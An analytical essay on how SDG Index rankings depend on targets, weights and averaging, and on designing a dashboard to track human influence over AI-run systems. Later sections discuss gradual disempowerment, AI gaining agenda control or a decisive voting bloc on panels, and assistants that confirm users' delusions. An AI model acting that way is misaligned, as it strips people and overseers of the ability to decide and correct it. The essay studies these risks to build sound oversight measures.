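The 2019 edition's bounds for the gender equality goal illustrate this. The bounds for women's share of parliamentary seats are 48.8 percentage points apart, so each percentage point adds 100 / 48.8 = 2.05 points to the score. Women's labour force participation, as a percentage of men's, is scored from 21.5 to 100, so each percentage point adds 1.27. If the target for seats were 40%, each percentage point of seats would add 2.58. The two invented countries below are scored on these two indicators alone.

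| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Women's share of seats (%) | 20 | 35 |
| Women's participation (% of men's) | 90 | 65 |
| Average score if the target value for seats is 50 | **62.9** | 62.3 |
| Average score if the target value for seats is 40 | 67.9 | **71.3** |

Country A leads with a target value of 50, and Country B leads with 40. Neither parliament has changed.

Changing a target affects scores more when the change is large relative to the whole scale. For fine particles in the air, the 2019 scale runs from 87 micrograms down to 6.3. Replacing 6.3 with the WHO's limit of 5 would lower the points per microgram from 1.24 to 1.22, which would hardly affect any country's rank. Larger changes are easy to find. The next table uses the 2018 bounds to show what would happen if SDSN gave full marks at the green threshold.

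| Indicator | Points per unit now | Points per unit with the green threshold as target value | Weight multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homicides per 100,000 people | 2.65 | 2.74 | 1.03 |
| Deaths under five per 1,000 live births | 0.78 | 0.95 | 1.21 |
| Women's seats in parliament (%) | 2.05 | 2.58 | 1.26 |
| Corruption Perceptions Index | 1.32 | 2.13 | 1.61 |
| Wastewater that receives treatment (%) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
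| Cereal yield (tonnes per hectare) | 12.5 | 52.6 | 4.21 |

These multipliers apply only to countries that haven't reached the green threshold. For countries beyond it, the weight would drop to zero, because they would already have 100 points. Rich countries would then tie on many social indicators, and their rankings would depend much more on the indicators where they still do badly, including the environmental ones.

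SDSN acknowledges in its 2026 methodology that the choice of upper and lower bounds can affect countries' rankings. It publishes sensitivity tests of the weights and of the type of average, but doesn't mention any test of the target values.

In the OECD's formula, by contrast, one unit of an indicator shortens the distance by 1 divided by the standard deviation, whatever the target value. A stricter target value adds the same amount to the distance of every country that had not reached the old one, so the gaps between those countries stay the same. The order of a country's problems can still change; confidence in the courts, for example, would look less urgent with a lower target value. A different target value may therefore change an OECD government's list of priorities, and in the SDG Index it may also change the country's rank.

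### Equal weights and unequal influence

SDSN gives every goal the same weight because the experts it consulted could not agree on which goals matter more and because governments committed to treating all the goals equally. It also weights indicators equally within each goal, so the number of indicators per goal makes a large difference, as Papadimitriou and colleagues point out. In 2019 the health goal had 14 indicators and the inequality goal had one, the Gini coefficient, which measures income inequality on a scale from 0 to 100. The Gini therefore counted 14 times as much as any single health indicator.

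With that year's bounds, a country that halved its child deaths from 50 to 25 per 1,000 births gained 0.08 points on the overall index through the child mortality indicator, while a country that lowered its Gini index by one point gained 0.17. Halving child deaths would also raise life expectancy and perhaps reduce newborn deaths, both of which have their own indicators, but it is hard to believe anyone would have chosen these relative values deliberately.

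Goals that move together also have more influence on the overall index than they would from their weights alone. Countries with good health tend to have good schools, electricity and roads as well, so averaging the goals counts much of the same success several times. In the 2019 data, the health goal had a correlation of 0.93 with the overall index, and life on land had 0.14, though each had a weight of one seventeenth.

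How to handle missing data is another choice. When a country had no data for a whole goal in 2019, SDSN gave it the average score of its region. Afghanistan had no poverty figures, so its score for ending poverty was the average for Eastern Europe and Central Asia.

### When good scores make up for bad ones

An average allows compensation, meaning a good score on one indicator or goal makes up for a bad score on another. A country with 100 on education and 0 on climate action gets the same average for the two as a country with 50 on both. *The Unsustainable Development Index*, a 2026 preprint, calculates that a country can always lose one point on any goal and gain one on any other without changing its overall SDG Index score.

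In the preprint's figures for 2025, Spain scored 81.0 overall and Peru 72.7. Peru was 23 points ahead on responsible consumption and production and 11 ahead on climate action, but Spain's 39-point lead on industry and infrastructure alone was enough to offset both.

Statisticians often suggest the geometric mean as a remedy. Instead of adding 17 scores and dividing by 17, they multiply the scores and take the 17th root, which lowers the result when the scores are uneven. The effect can be small. A country with 80 on sixteen goals and 40 on the other has an ordinary average of 77.6 and a geometric mean of 76.8. In the preprint, the rankings from the two averages had a correlation of 0.99. The geometric mean also has a drawback, because a single score of zero makes the whole result zero.

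SDSN keeps the ordinary average for the Index and addresses compensation only in the dashboards, where it colours each goal by its two worst indicators. It gives the example of high-income countries that do well on most indicators for the hunger goal but have unsustainable diets and farming.

But the rule makes a goal's colour depend on how many indicators it has. Suppose a country has a one-in-five chance of being red on each indicator, independently of the others. The chance that at least two are red, which makes the whole goal red, is 10 per cent with three indicators and 80 per cent with 14. In practice the difference is smaller, because a country that does badly on one health indicator tends to do badly on others. Even so, SDSN can make a goal look worse just by adding indicators.

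The rule also works only within a goal, and it affects only the colours, not the scores or the ranking, which newspapers usually print. The same weakness would matter in a dashboard of human influence over AI-run systems. If the dashboard averaged people's influence through purchases with their influence through votes, a society could keep a respectable score after its voters had lost nearly all control, as long as shops still responded to customers.

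### The 2019 audit

The most thorough test of the SDG Index is the JRC audit, in which Papadimitriou and colleagues calculated the 2019 index 4,000 times, randomly varying three choices. Each time, they used either all 85 indicators or a smaller set without those that had awkward statistical properties, combined the goals with either the ordinary or the geometric average, and changed the weight of each goal by up to 25 per cent in either direction.

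Most countries kept roughly the same position. The auditors calculated an interval of likely ranks for each of the 162 countries, calling it a 90 per cent interval in the text and a 95 per cent interval in the annex. The intervals were about 13 places wide on average, and ten places or fewer for about 40 per cent of countries. Denmark ranked first throughout its interval. Countries in the middle of the ranking moved more than those at either end.

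A few countries had very wide intervals. Singapore ranked 66th in the published index, but its interval covered 57 places, from 43rd to 100th. Bosnia and Herzegovina's covered 49. The auditors think this is probably because these countries have very uneven scores. The choice of average alone pushed Bosnia and Herzegovina down 27 places and Singapore down 26, though the typical country moved only about four.

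The auditors conclude from these results that a difference of two or three places is not meaningful but a difference of ten is. SDSN repeats this rule of thumb in its 2026 methodology. The rule is reasonable for most countries, but too generous for the 14 per cent whose intervals are wider than 20 places. It also doesn't cover differences between three and ten places. In 2026, for example, the United States ranks four places above China with a score 0.6 points higher, and it would be unwise to read much into that lead.

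The auditors took all the target values and lower bounds as given, so their intervals leave out one of the largest sets of choices behind the index. Changing the target value for women's seats from 50 to 40 would multiply that indicator's weight by 1.26, about as much as the largest change the auditors made to a goal's weight. But that is only one indicator out of 85, and changes to different target values would partly cancel out. Varying all the target values at once would probably move most countries little and those with uneven scores a lot. This is a guess, though, and the auditors' "fairly robust" verdict doesn't cover changes to target values.

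Testing how much the ranking depends on the choice of targets would not be difficult. SDSN publishes its data, and many indicators have several defensible target values, such as the number in the goals, the green threshold, an expert limit and the average of the top five countries. Researchers could choose among these at random and recalculate the ranking 4,000 times, as the auditors did with the weights. The audit is seven years old, and SDSN now uses 101 global indicators instead of 85.

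### Rich countries at the top

The auditors considered the environmental goals the main challenge in constructing the index. Responsible consumption and production (goal 12) has a correlation of −0.68 with the overall index, so countries with high overall scores tend to do badly on it. The correlation for climate action (goal 13) is −0.20, about the weakest the auditors would distinguish from chance. In 2019 Denmark ranked first overall but 143rd on goal 12, and the Central African Republic ranked last overall but second on goal 13.

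Wackernagel (2017) complained that the SDGs are largely development goals and neglect sustainability. The anthropologist Jason Hickel took up the criticism in a 2020 *Foreign Policy* article, later republished by Revista IDEES as *The World's Sustainable Development Goals Aren't Sustainable* (2021). Sweden led the index in 2020 with a score of 84.7, yet its people used about 32 tonnes of natural resources each, including those used to make imported goods. The world average is about 12 tonnes, and Hickel puts the sustainable level at about 7. He argues that the leaders of such an index should set a standard that every country could reach without wrecking the planet, and that Sweden doesn't.

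Hickel blames the way SDSN calculates the index. Thirteen of the 17 goals are mostly about development, so good results there outweigh bad results on the other four. The same happens within some goals, such as the one on cities, which had three development indicators and one environmental one. Most environmental indicators also count damage where it occurs rather than where people consume the products, so a rich country looks cleaner after its factories move abroad.

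Hickel has built an index that takes resource use into account, and its ranking has little in common with the SDG Index's. Cuba and Costa Rica lead Hickel's ranking, according to Global Policy Forum (2019). Social Watch's *Snakes and ladders in sustainable development indexing* notes that Finland and Norway are in the top ten of the SDG Index and the bottom ten of Hickel's, although both indexes draw on the same international databases.

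Lafortune, Sachs and Schmidt-Traub (2020), who co-wrote the SDG Index, replied a few weeks later in *It's Called the Sustainable Development Goals Index for a Reason* that a poor environmental result enters fully into the average. This is true, but good results also enter fully, and Hickel objects that they cancel out the bad ones. Lafortune and colleagues also cite the audit as evidence that the rankings are robust. The auditors did find them robust, but they also recommended considering the geometric average and making the conflict with goals 12 and 13 clear to readers.

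They make a stronger case about the dashboards, which rated rich countries red on several environmental goals, and about countries' effects abroad, which SDSN calls spillovers. The index includes several spillover indicators, and SDSN also publishes a separate spillover ranking. In 2020, Sweden ranked first in the main ranking and 137th in the spillover ranking. Hickel was therefore wrong that SDSN ignores the damage, but someone who looks only at the main ranking won't see it. The 2026 preprint reports a correlation of −0.82 between the SDG Index and the spillover scores, where a lower spillover score means more harm to other countries.

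SDSN leaves out the resource use figure that Hickel cites because it adds up very different materials by weight. A kilogram of sand counts the same as a kilogram of coal, though they do very different harm. Lafortune, Sachs and Schmidt-Traub write that even a kilogram of crops has a different footprint in a humid country than in a dry one. They conclude that it is very difficult to compare countries on this measure or to define a target for it. SDSN requires a definable best value for each indicator, so resource use is one of the subjects its index leaves out.

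Their best argument is that the high rank of European countries reflects the SDGs themselves. Governments wrote thirteen goals that are mainly about people and four that are mainly about nature, so any index that treats the 17 goals equally will favour countries that look after their own people well. On this view, Hickel's objection applies to the Agenda rather than to SDSN's calculations. This defends the index as a measure of the SDGs, but not as a guide to which countries others should copy.

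To limit compensation, the 2026 preprint sets minimum scores of 80 for goal 12 (consumption) and 95 for goal 13 (climate), the two goals that Hickel's critics and defenders argue about most. These minimums correspond roughly to 6.3 tonnes of materials and 2 tonnes of carbon emissions per person a year. The preprint compares countries in pairs, and a country below either minimum loses some of its advantage over every other country, in proportion to the shortfall.

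The preprint also varies the two minimums. This comes closest to a recent test of target values, though the minimums apply to whole goals, not indicators. The rankings stay much the same. Their correlation with goal 12 is −0.46 with minimums of 75 and 90, −0.41 with 80 and 95, and −0.32 with 90 and 95.

The ranking reverses only when the preprint adds a veto, so that no country below either minimum can rank above a country that meets both. Of the 108 countries with complete data, 35 meet both minimums. Most of these are poor, and none are high-income. Finland falls from 1st to 25th place, and the United States ranks 95th. The correlation with goal 12 rises to +0.51, but the correlation with the goal of ending poverty falls to −0.42. Countries with more poverty now tend to rank higher, so this ranking would also be a poor guide for governments.

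## What could a dashboard of human influence over AI-run systems measure?

SDG dashboards start from aims that governments wrote down, and even then the choice of indicators can change the rankings. No such list exists for human influence over AI-run systems, so anyone building a dashboard for it would first have to describe what influence people have now and how they might lose it.

### Why influence might fade

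Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, without any event that looks like a takeover. They think these systems serve people partly because they depend on people. Several later proposals build on this account.

A firm needs workers, so it has to pay them, and they then steer production by what they buy. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. A song or a custom spreads only if people like it enough to pass it on. This dependence strengthens the influence people exercise on purpose, through votes and consumer choice. If AI can do the work, staff the offices and write the songs, firms and governments can ignore people much more easily, even if people can still vote.

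Losses in one area can also cause losses in another. The owners of firms that rely on AI could use their wealth to shape the news and lobby governments for laws that make them even richer. Competition makes the process hard to stop, because a firm that keeps people involved in its decisions for their own sake may lose customers to a cheaper rival. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the loss of human influence could become practically irreversible.

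The argument depends on how much of people's influence comes from being needed. One reason to doubt the argument is that many rich countries spend a large part of their budgets on pensioners, most of whom do no paid work, because pensioners vote and everyone else expects to grow old. So law and custom can protect people whose work the economy doesn't need. But pensioners live among working people who would object if the government abandoned their parents, and no society has yet reached the point where hardly anyone's work is needed. A dashboard could help show early on which view is closer to the truth.

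### Measures for the economy, culture and politics

For the economy, Kulveit and colleagues suggest looking beyond workers' share of national income. They would also track the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision, and how wealth is divided between industries that rely on AI and those that rely on people.

Proposed cultural measures include the share of widely consumed content made mainly by AI, how common and deep people's attachments to AI companions are, and whether ideas and customs pass between people differently as AI spreads.

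In politics, they would monitor how complex legislation is, since people can hardly influence laws they can't understand. They would also monitor the role of AI in courts, policy-making and the security services, and check whether democratic procedures still change what governments do.

Some of these are much easier to measure than others. Statisticians already publish labour's share of income, but to count the decisions that AI "mainly" makes, someone would have to decide how to classify cases where a manager approves an AI system's shortlist after a quick look. The last political measure comes closest to human influence itself and is probably the hardest, because a researcher would need to know what a government would have done if people had voted differently.

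Kulveit and colleagues admit that outside reference points are lacking, and they leave open the thresholds at which human influence would be in serious danger. The WHO could set a limit for fine particles because it could count deaths, which don't depend on people's opinions, but human influence has no comparable measure. The problem is greatest for culture, because if AI shapes what people want, asking them whether they get what they want won't reveal much.

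### Two attempts to track power

The website *Tracking AI Influence* was motivated by the gradual disempowerment argument. It collects measures of AI's influence over economic, cultural and social systems, along with recent news. It is the closest equivalent to the SDG dashboards so far, but its stated aim is to monitor AI's influence, and it doesn't define a level that would be too high.

The AI Power Disparity Index is still only a design. It would describe the power that universities, civil society, the technology sector and governments have over one another. For each pair of groups, experts would assess factors including the resources one group has, the ways it can use them, which of the other group's actions it can affect and how strongly. The designers recommend settling the details by the Delphi method, in which experts answer several rounds of questions anonymously and see a summary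 of everyone's answers before each new round. The designers expect to find that the technology sector is gaining power over the other three groups.

The index would deliberately have no target value. Its designers don't want to reduce the disparities to zero, because some are desirable. Governments, for instance, should have more power over regulation than companies do. The designers would follow a ten-step handbook by the OECD and the JRC, which includes normalisation and weighting but has no separate step for choosing a target value.

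A larger gap for this question is that the index measures only the power of some people over others. If AI systems took over most decisions inside all four groups at the same pace, the balance between the groups might hardly change, and the index would miss the shift that Kulveit and colleagues worry about.

### Counting who can decide

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), from the American policy research organisation RAND, takes a more direct approach. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. Its basic unit is the decisive coalition, a set of members who get their way whenever they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if it stops being decisive when any one member leaves. The paper proposes measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to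 them.

For example, a hypothetical appeals panel in a benefits office has five members and decides by majority. Any three members who agree form a minimal coalition, so there are ten possible minimal coalitions.

| Panel | Size of a minimal coalition | Only people | People and AI | Only AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Three people, two AI systems | 3 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Two people, three AI systems | 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
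| Three people, after the office cuts two seats | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

With two AI systems on the panel, the three people still hold a majority, but they can decide without an AI vote only if they all agree. With three AI systems, people can't decide anything without an AI vote.

Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways people lose decisions to AI. One is disenfranchisement, where fewer people have a role in the decision, as when the office cuts two seats. Another is enfranchisement of AI, which changes who is in the coalitions but not their size. The last is agenda control, where AI determines which options reach the people who decide. If an AI system selects which 50 of 1,000 appeals the panel hears, people can hold all five seats and the first row of the table still applies, so counting seats would not reveal this loss of influence.

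The model also has a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition decides everything. Suppose the three AI systems on the panel run the same model and always vote alike. They then win every vote, and the two people's votes never change the outcome. An analyst who worked only from the voting rules would still count ten minimal coalitions, so the metrics need data on how members actually vote. The end state doesn't have to involve AI, since one official who decides every case alone is also a single minimal coalition. Telling these cases apart requires the metric on membership.

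Moon and Boudreaux suggest using the end state to judge how far a society is from the point of no return. The end state is therefore more like the SDG Index's lower bound than a target value, because it defines the worst result but not what would be good enough. They also recommend that policymakers consider minimum requirements for human participation in high-stakes areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure, but they give no numbers. The minimums should depend on what each area needs for its decisions to be legitimate and reversible.

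They also recommend that organisations assess whether they could go back to human decisions if they had to. A benefits office could test this by handling a week of claims without AI and counting how many its staff complete correctly. The coalition metrics don't measure this ability, and a panel can have five human members who no longer know how to judge a case.

In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux lists simpler trends to watch: how often people override an AI system's recommendation, how much time people have to decide, and whether the AI handles one task or many. Boudreaux considers the trend more important than any single value, since thousands of sensible decisions to delegate can leave no human really deciding anything. Moon and Boudreaux's institute is now developing "agency audits", which would estimate how a new AI model affects human decision-making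 when organisations start using it.

### Influence inside a conversation

The largest body of data concerns individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the researchers had worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, and others work at Anthropic.

They call a person disempowered to the extent that the person has false beliefs about reality, makes inauthentic value judgements, or acts against their own values. Since a transcript seldom reveals someone's real values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out conversations with negligible relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". A conversation counts as severe if, for example, the assistant confirms a user's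 delusions or the user hands over many personal decisions.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, about one in 1,300. The other two kinds each appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. But if an assistant has 100 million conversations a day, 0.076 per cent is 76,000 of them. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some form of disempowerment, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software.

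Sometimes the user later showed that harm had happened, for instance by expressing regret about a message the assistant had written. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users actually held distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and that they had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. They regard these figures as lower bounds, because people who regret something rarely go back to tell the chatbot.

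These rates are less exact than they look. The raters agreed well with human judges, with more than 95 per cent of ratings within one level of the human rating, but on a four-level scale this still allows many confusions between "moderate" and "severe". Severe cases are so rare that rating a few moderate ones as severe can change the rate a lot. The data also come from one company's assistant, and the models have changed since.

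Sharma and colleagues set no target, though for severe cases a lower rate is clearly better. They also found that the share of user-rated conversations with at least moderate potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. They are unsure why, since the mix of people who send ratings may have changed.

Even a perfect score on this measure would not rule out gradual disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues point out that people can see the world accurately and act on their own values without getting the outcomes they want. For example, a well-informed claimant who files an excellent appeal has no influence on the office if it ignores appeals.

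### What adoption figures leave out

Several of the proposed measures track how much people use AI or how much they leave to it, but these figures don't separate use that empowers people from use that disempowers them. Programmers who let AI write all their code may have lost control of their work, or they may be building things they could never have built before. More songs made with AI could mean that AI is displacing musicians, or that people who never learned an instrument are now composing.

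Boudreaux can now use AI to write apps and simulations that used to be out of reach, and feels more capable for it. But Boudreaux also worries about accepting whatever the model offers, and so tries to write down ideas before asking it anything. A survey on AI use would record the same answer for both experiences.

People who leave a decision to AI may still have influence over it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that people who delegate may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. A dashboard could measure these directly. Staff in an office that uses AI for 90 per cent of its decisions but can cancel the contract next month may have more influence than staff in one that uses AI for 40 per cent and has no other way to do the work.

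Lost skills have the same problem. Sharma and colleagues, for example, don't count it as disempowerment when sailors can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) does give a threshold. Its mathematical model links people's capability to how much they delegate, assuming that people need practice to learn and forget what they don't use. Calibrated to education, medicine, navigation and aviation, the model has a critical threshold of about 0.85 on its own scale. Such definite numbers are rare, but this one concerns skill, and a skill matters for influence only if people need it to question or change what the AI does.

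Boudreaux's first trend, how often people override AI recommendations, has a flaw similar to that of adoption figures, though it looks more promising. In a hypothetical example, AI makes 1,000 recommendations in each of two offices.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 20 |
| Wrong recommendations that reviewers override | 20 | 20 |
| Override rate | **2%** | **2%** |
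| Share of errors that reviewers catch | 20% | 100% |

Two offices can have the same override rate even though reviewers in Office A approve nearly everything and reviewers in Office B catch every mistake. A falling override rate could therefore be good or bad news. A higher share of errors caught is clearly better, and an office could estimate that share by slipping some cases with known errors into its reviewers' normal work. Reviewers who suspect a test may be more careful than usual, so the estimate would probably be a little too high.

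Adoption and override rates belong with the indicators that the OECD leaves without a target value because it is unclear whether they should rise or fall. A dashboard could still publish these rates, ideally next to interviews with the people who do the work, as long as it kept the rates out of the score.

However, a score that leaves out figures without a direction may miss rapid changes, because the measures that are easiest to score may be formal ones, such as whether the law gives claimants a right of appeal. If the score stayed high while AI's share of decisions rose from 10 to 90 per cent in three years, readers should be able to see both facts on the same page.

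### What the SDG indicators already ask

Governments have never agreed on indicators of influence over AI, but target 16.7, on inclusive decision-making, has two official indicators of influence over government.

The first, indicator 16.7.1, compares the people who hold public positions with the population as a whole. The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), an organisation of national parliaments, and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) are responsible for it. A value of 1 means that a group's share of positions matches its share of the working-age population. According to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026*, the value for women is 0.80 in the public service, based on 155 countries and territories, and 0.88 in the judiciary, based on 131. Only 86 countries have trend data for the public service, and the value there rose from 0.75 to 0.79 in about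 a decade. The IPU has also set its own targets for 15 per cent of members of parliament to be aged 30 or under and 35 per cent to be 40 or under. The actual shares are 2.8 and 19 per cent.

Holding a position doesn't guarantee influence. Women are often well represented in clerical jobs and lower courts but much less so in senior positions, though the figures by seniority come mostly from richer countries. In parliaments, 91 per cent of committee chairs are over 40. The IPU considers this important because chairs shape agendas and so affect which proposals advance. Moon and Boudreaux make the same point about AI, and indicator 16.7.1 would not change if an AI system drafted the agenda for a representative committee.

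The second indicator, 16.7.2, is based on a survey. The UN's *SDG indicator metadata* (2023) gives two questions, one on how much the political system allows "people like you" to have a say in what the government does, and one on how much it allows them to influence politics. People answer on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "a great deal". National statistical offices are supposed to run the survey at least every two years, outside election periods, and UNDP compiles the results. Statisticians take the percentage of people who answer "some" or more to each question and average the two.

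The decision to count "some" has a large effect. SDG16Now's *Target 16.7* reports results on both questions from the World Values Survey, which asked the first of them in 70 countries. On having a say, 32 per cent answered "some" and 31 per cent gave a stronger answer. On influence, the figures were 34 and 13 per cent. The UN's rule gives

(63 + 47) / 2 = 55 per cent

Without the "some" answers, the result would be

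(31 + 13) / 2 = 22 per cent

Official data are still limited. In 2023 the UN had no globally comparable official dataset for this indicator, because countries used different questions and scales. UNDP's 2026 figures cover 83 countries, and the published results, which are for the question on having a say, show that less than half of people believe they have one. In the World Values Survey, 63 per cent answered at least "some". The two sets cover different countries, which may explain part of the gap, but a gap this wide is a reason not to rely on either source to measure small changes. In Europe and North America, only about a third of people feel they have a say.

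Reporting on the rest of Goal 16 has improved. According to IISD's *A Decade Lost*, 56 per cent of countries now report on at least one of its targets, up from 23 per cent in 2019. Goal 16 is still among the goals with the most data gaps. *Promoting Progress on SDG 16 and SDG 5* (Granelli, Sourek and colleagues, 2025) calls data from civil society indispensable for target 16.7 and reports severe funding cuts to the organisations that collect them. SDG16Now adds measures of clean elections, civil liberties and effective parliaments from International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that supports democracy. It argues that the official indicators are necessary but insufficient because they don't cover the quality of the institutions.

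The UN limits the two survey questions to public decisions, though their wording suggests a broader scope, so they don't cover a bank's automated loan refusals or a platform's rules. Statistical offices could add a version about the AI-run systems people deal with, such as "How much can people like you change a decision that a computer made about you?"

People's feelings may also be a poor guide to their influence. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. A friendly chatbot might therefore raise the share of an office's claimants who feel heard without changing any decisions. Survey answers would be most useful alongside a record of outcomes, such as the share of objections that changed the result.

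The table sorts eight candidate measures by whether a change in one direction is plainly better.

| Measure | Is the direction clear? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share of refused benefit claimants who can get a person to review their case | Yes, higher is better | Those who don't want a review lose nothing. The share who actually get one is less clear, because better decisions lead to fewer requests. |
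| Share of planted errors that reviewers catch | Yes, higher is better | It shows whether people notice mistakes, however good the AI is. |
| Share of AI conversations with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | Yes, lower is better | People don't benefit when an assistant confirms a delusion. |
| Share of people who feel they have a say in government | Yes, higher is better | The direction is clear, but the feeling can grow while actual influence shrinks. |
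| Human membership of decisive coalitions | Only in some areas | People have reason to want it in courts and armies, but not in a spam filter. |
| Labour's share of national income | Mostly, higher is better | A fall weakens workers' bargaining power, though people may gain influence through ownership instead. |
| How often people override AI recommendations | No | A low rate can mean accurate AI or careless reviewers. |
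| Share of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes | No | It doesn't show whether people can still change or reverse the decisions. |

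## Which kind of target would suit which measure of human influence?

The analogy between SDG indicators and measures of human influence is weak in one place, because governments agreed on the aims of the SDGs but people have not agreed how much influence over AI they want to keep. The reasoning about when each kind of target is justified still applies, since it depends mostly on what an indicator measures and how much anyone knows about it.

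### A universal floor for appeals

Everyone seems to be owed a chance to reach an official who can reverse an automated decision, so a universal floor suits this measure. If a benefits office's AI refuses a woman's claim because it has confused her records with somebody else's, it doesn't help her that the office decides 99 claims in 100 correctly. The target is for 100 per cent of refused claimants to be able to reach such an official, and setting it doesn't require an expert.

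Defining which officials count is harder than setting the target number. If any official counted, a country could reach 100 by passing a law, just as OECD members reached distance zero on access to information. A stricter definition would count officials only if they can overturn the decision themselves, can see the evidence the AI used and have to answer within, say, a month. With the office's consent, researchers could submit made-up claims that the AI will refuse, appeal against the refusals and count how many appeals reach such an official. If 380 out of 400 do, the country scores 95, give or take two points. The researchers should also check what the 20 failed appeals have in common, because they may all come from claimants without internet access.

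Such a floor is practical because only some people use it. If an office refuses 100,000 claims a year, one in ten of the refused claimants asks for a review and a proper review takes two hours, the reviews take 20,000 hours, the work of about a dozen full-time officials. If the office decides 500,000 claims a year, requiring a person to spend two hours checking each one would take more than 600 officials and remove most of the benefit of the AI. So the floor should cover people who want to contest a decision, rather than every decision.

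If the woman wins her appeal, she gets her benefit, but the AI still applies the same rule to everybody else. A country could therefore score 100 while its people had no way to change the rules. Kulveit and colleagues also fear that AI systems could come to draft laws too complex for people to follow without AI help. The woman might then reach an official who couldn't tell whether the refusal was lawful. They propose requiring AI output in areas such as law to be understandable to people, which would make the floor more useful.

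For courts and appeals panels, the floor could instead be that no group of AI systems can decide a case without a person's vote. The target value is then zero AI-only coalitions that can decide a case. In the earlier example, the panel of three people and two AI systems meets this target, but the panel of two people and three AI systems doesn't.

The target for the share of AI conversations that severely distort a user's view of reality should also be zero. But Sharma and colleagues found rates so low that rating errors matter, so a dashboard's designers would have to choose a level that counts as zero, as the FAO does with hunger.

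### An expert threshold for running without AI

An expert threshold suits a measure with a known point of failure. How well a service could run without its AI seems the best candidate, because a service that can't work without AI has lost the option of going back. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people are permanently disempowered only if they lose both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. A country whose hospitals and tax offices can still work without AI has kept one such means. A dashboard could measure this with the week-without-AI test described earlier, by recording the share of normal work that staff complete correctly.

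Even in medicine, there is little evidence on how well people perform without AI once they have got used to it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cites only one direct study of this in doctors. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues looked at 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to spot growths during colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel). In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before AI was introduced and 22.4 per cent of 648 in the three months after.

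So they kept 79 per cent (22.4 / 28.4) of their earlier performance. With so few examinations, the true figure could be anywhere from about 63 to 94 per cent. The study was also not randomised, so the season or a change in the mix of patients may explain part of the drop.

Doctors know more about the harm that follows from missed growths. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a 2026 trial report, notes that a higher detection rate lowers the risk of bowel cancer after a colonoscopy and the risk of death. Experts could do for colonoscopy roughly what the WHO did for fine particles and estimate the extra deaths for each percentage point that doctors' detection rate falls through lost skill. If the risk rises steadily as detection falls, the estimate would not show where failure begins, and somebody would still have to decide how many missed cancers are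 too many.

No evidence yet establishes such a point for other services either. Park, Kim and Han calculated their critical value of 0.85 from a mathematical model of skill, not from observing a service break down. Kulveit and colleagues left the question of tipping points in human influence open in 2025, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the same question for military AI.

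An office can still work out a threshold of its own from two things it knows, the longest breakdown it wants to survive and the longest delay it will accept. If its staff can do a share *c* of the normal work without AI, then after *D* weeks the backlog is

(1 − c) × D

weeks of normal work. Say the office wants to get through a ten-week breakdown with a backlog of no more than two weeks. Then (1 − c) × 10 can be at most 2, so its staff must be able to do at least 80 per cent of the work. For an eight-week breakdown, 75 per cent is enough. For a whole year they need 96 per cent. If people want to be able to give up the AI for good, staff need to manage 100 per cent, or the office has to hire more of them, because otherwise the backlog never stops growing.

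The 80 per cent figure depends on the assumptions about ten weeks and two weeks, but anyone can see and dispute them. The office would also have to test its staff several times a year, because the drop in the Polish centres appeared within three months.

### Best performers for the sense of having a say

Some measures, such as the share of people who feel they have a say in government, have neither a minimum that each person is owed nor a known point of failure. No democracy is likely to reach 100 per cent, because every election has losers. Nobody knows whether 60 per cent is healthy and 50 per cent dangerous.

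The OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026), which covers 33 member countries and five candidates for membership, reports that trust in government is 47 percentage points higher among people who feel the political system gives them a say than among those who don't. This doesn't establish a threshold, because it doesn't show how far the share of people who feel heard can fall before a government starts to work badly. The cause may also run the other way, since people who trust their government for other reasons probably find it easier to believe that it listens.

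A best-performer target is the obvious choice for a survey question about whether people have a say, provided someone checks why the top countries score well. Where criticising the government is dangerous, people may tell an interviewer that they have a say even if they don't believe it, and their country could end up near the top. The average of the five highest-scoring countries with free elections would therefore be a better standard than the average of the top five overall.

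The target value also has to stay fixed, because AI is reaching many countries at about the same time and people everywhere may lose influence together. In the earlier ten-country example, an equal fall in every country left all the scores unchanged when the statisticians updated the target.

The survey shows no sign of such a fall so far. According to the OECD's *Views of government decision making on complex policy issues and trust*, 41 per cent of people across the OECD think their government is unlikely to change a policy in response to opposition, but views of its responsiveness have improved in the countries that took part before. That is a reason to fix the target value soon, while the figures are still rising.

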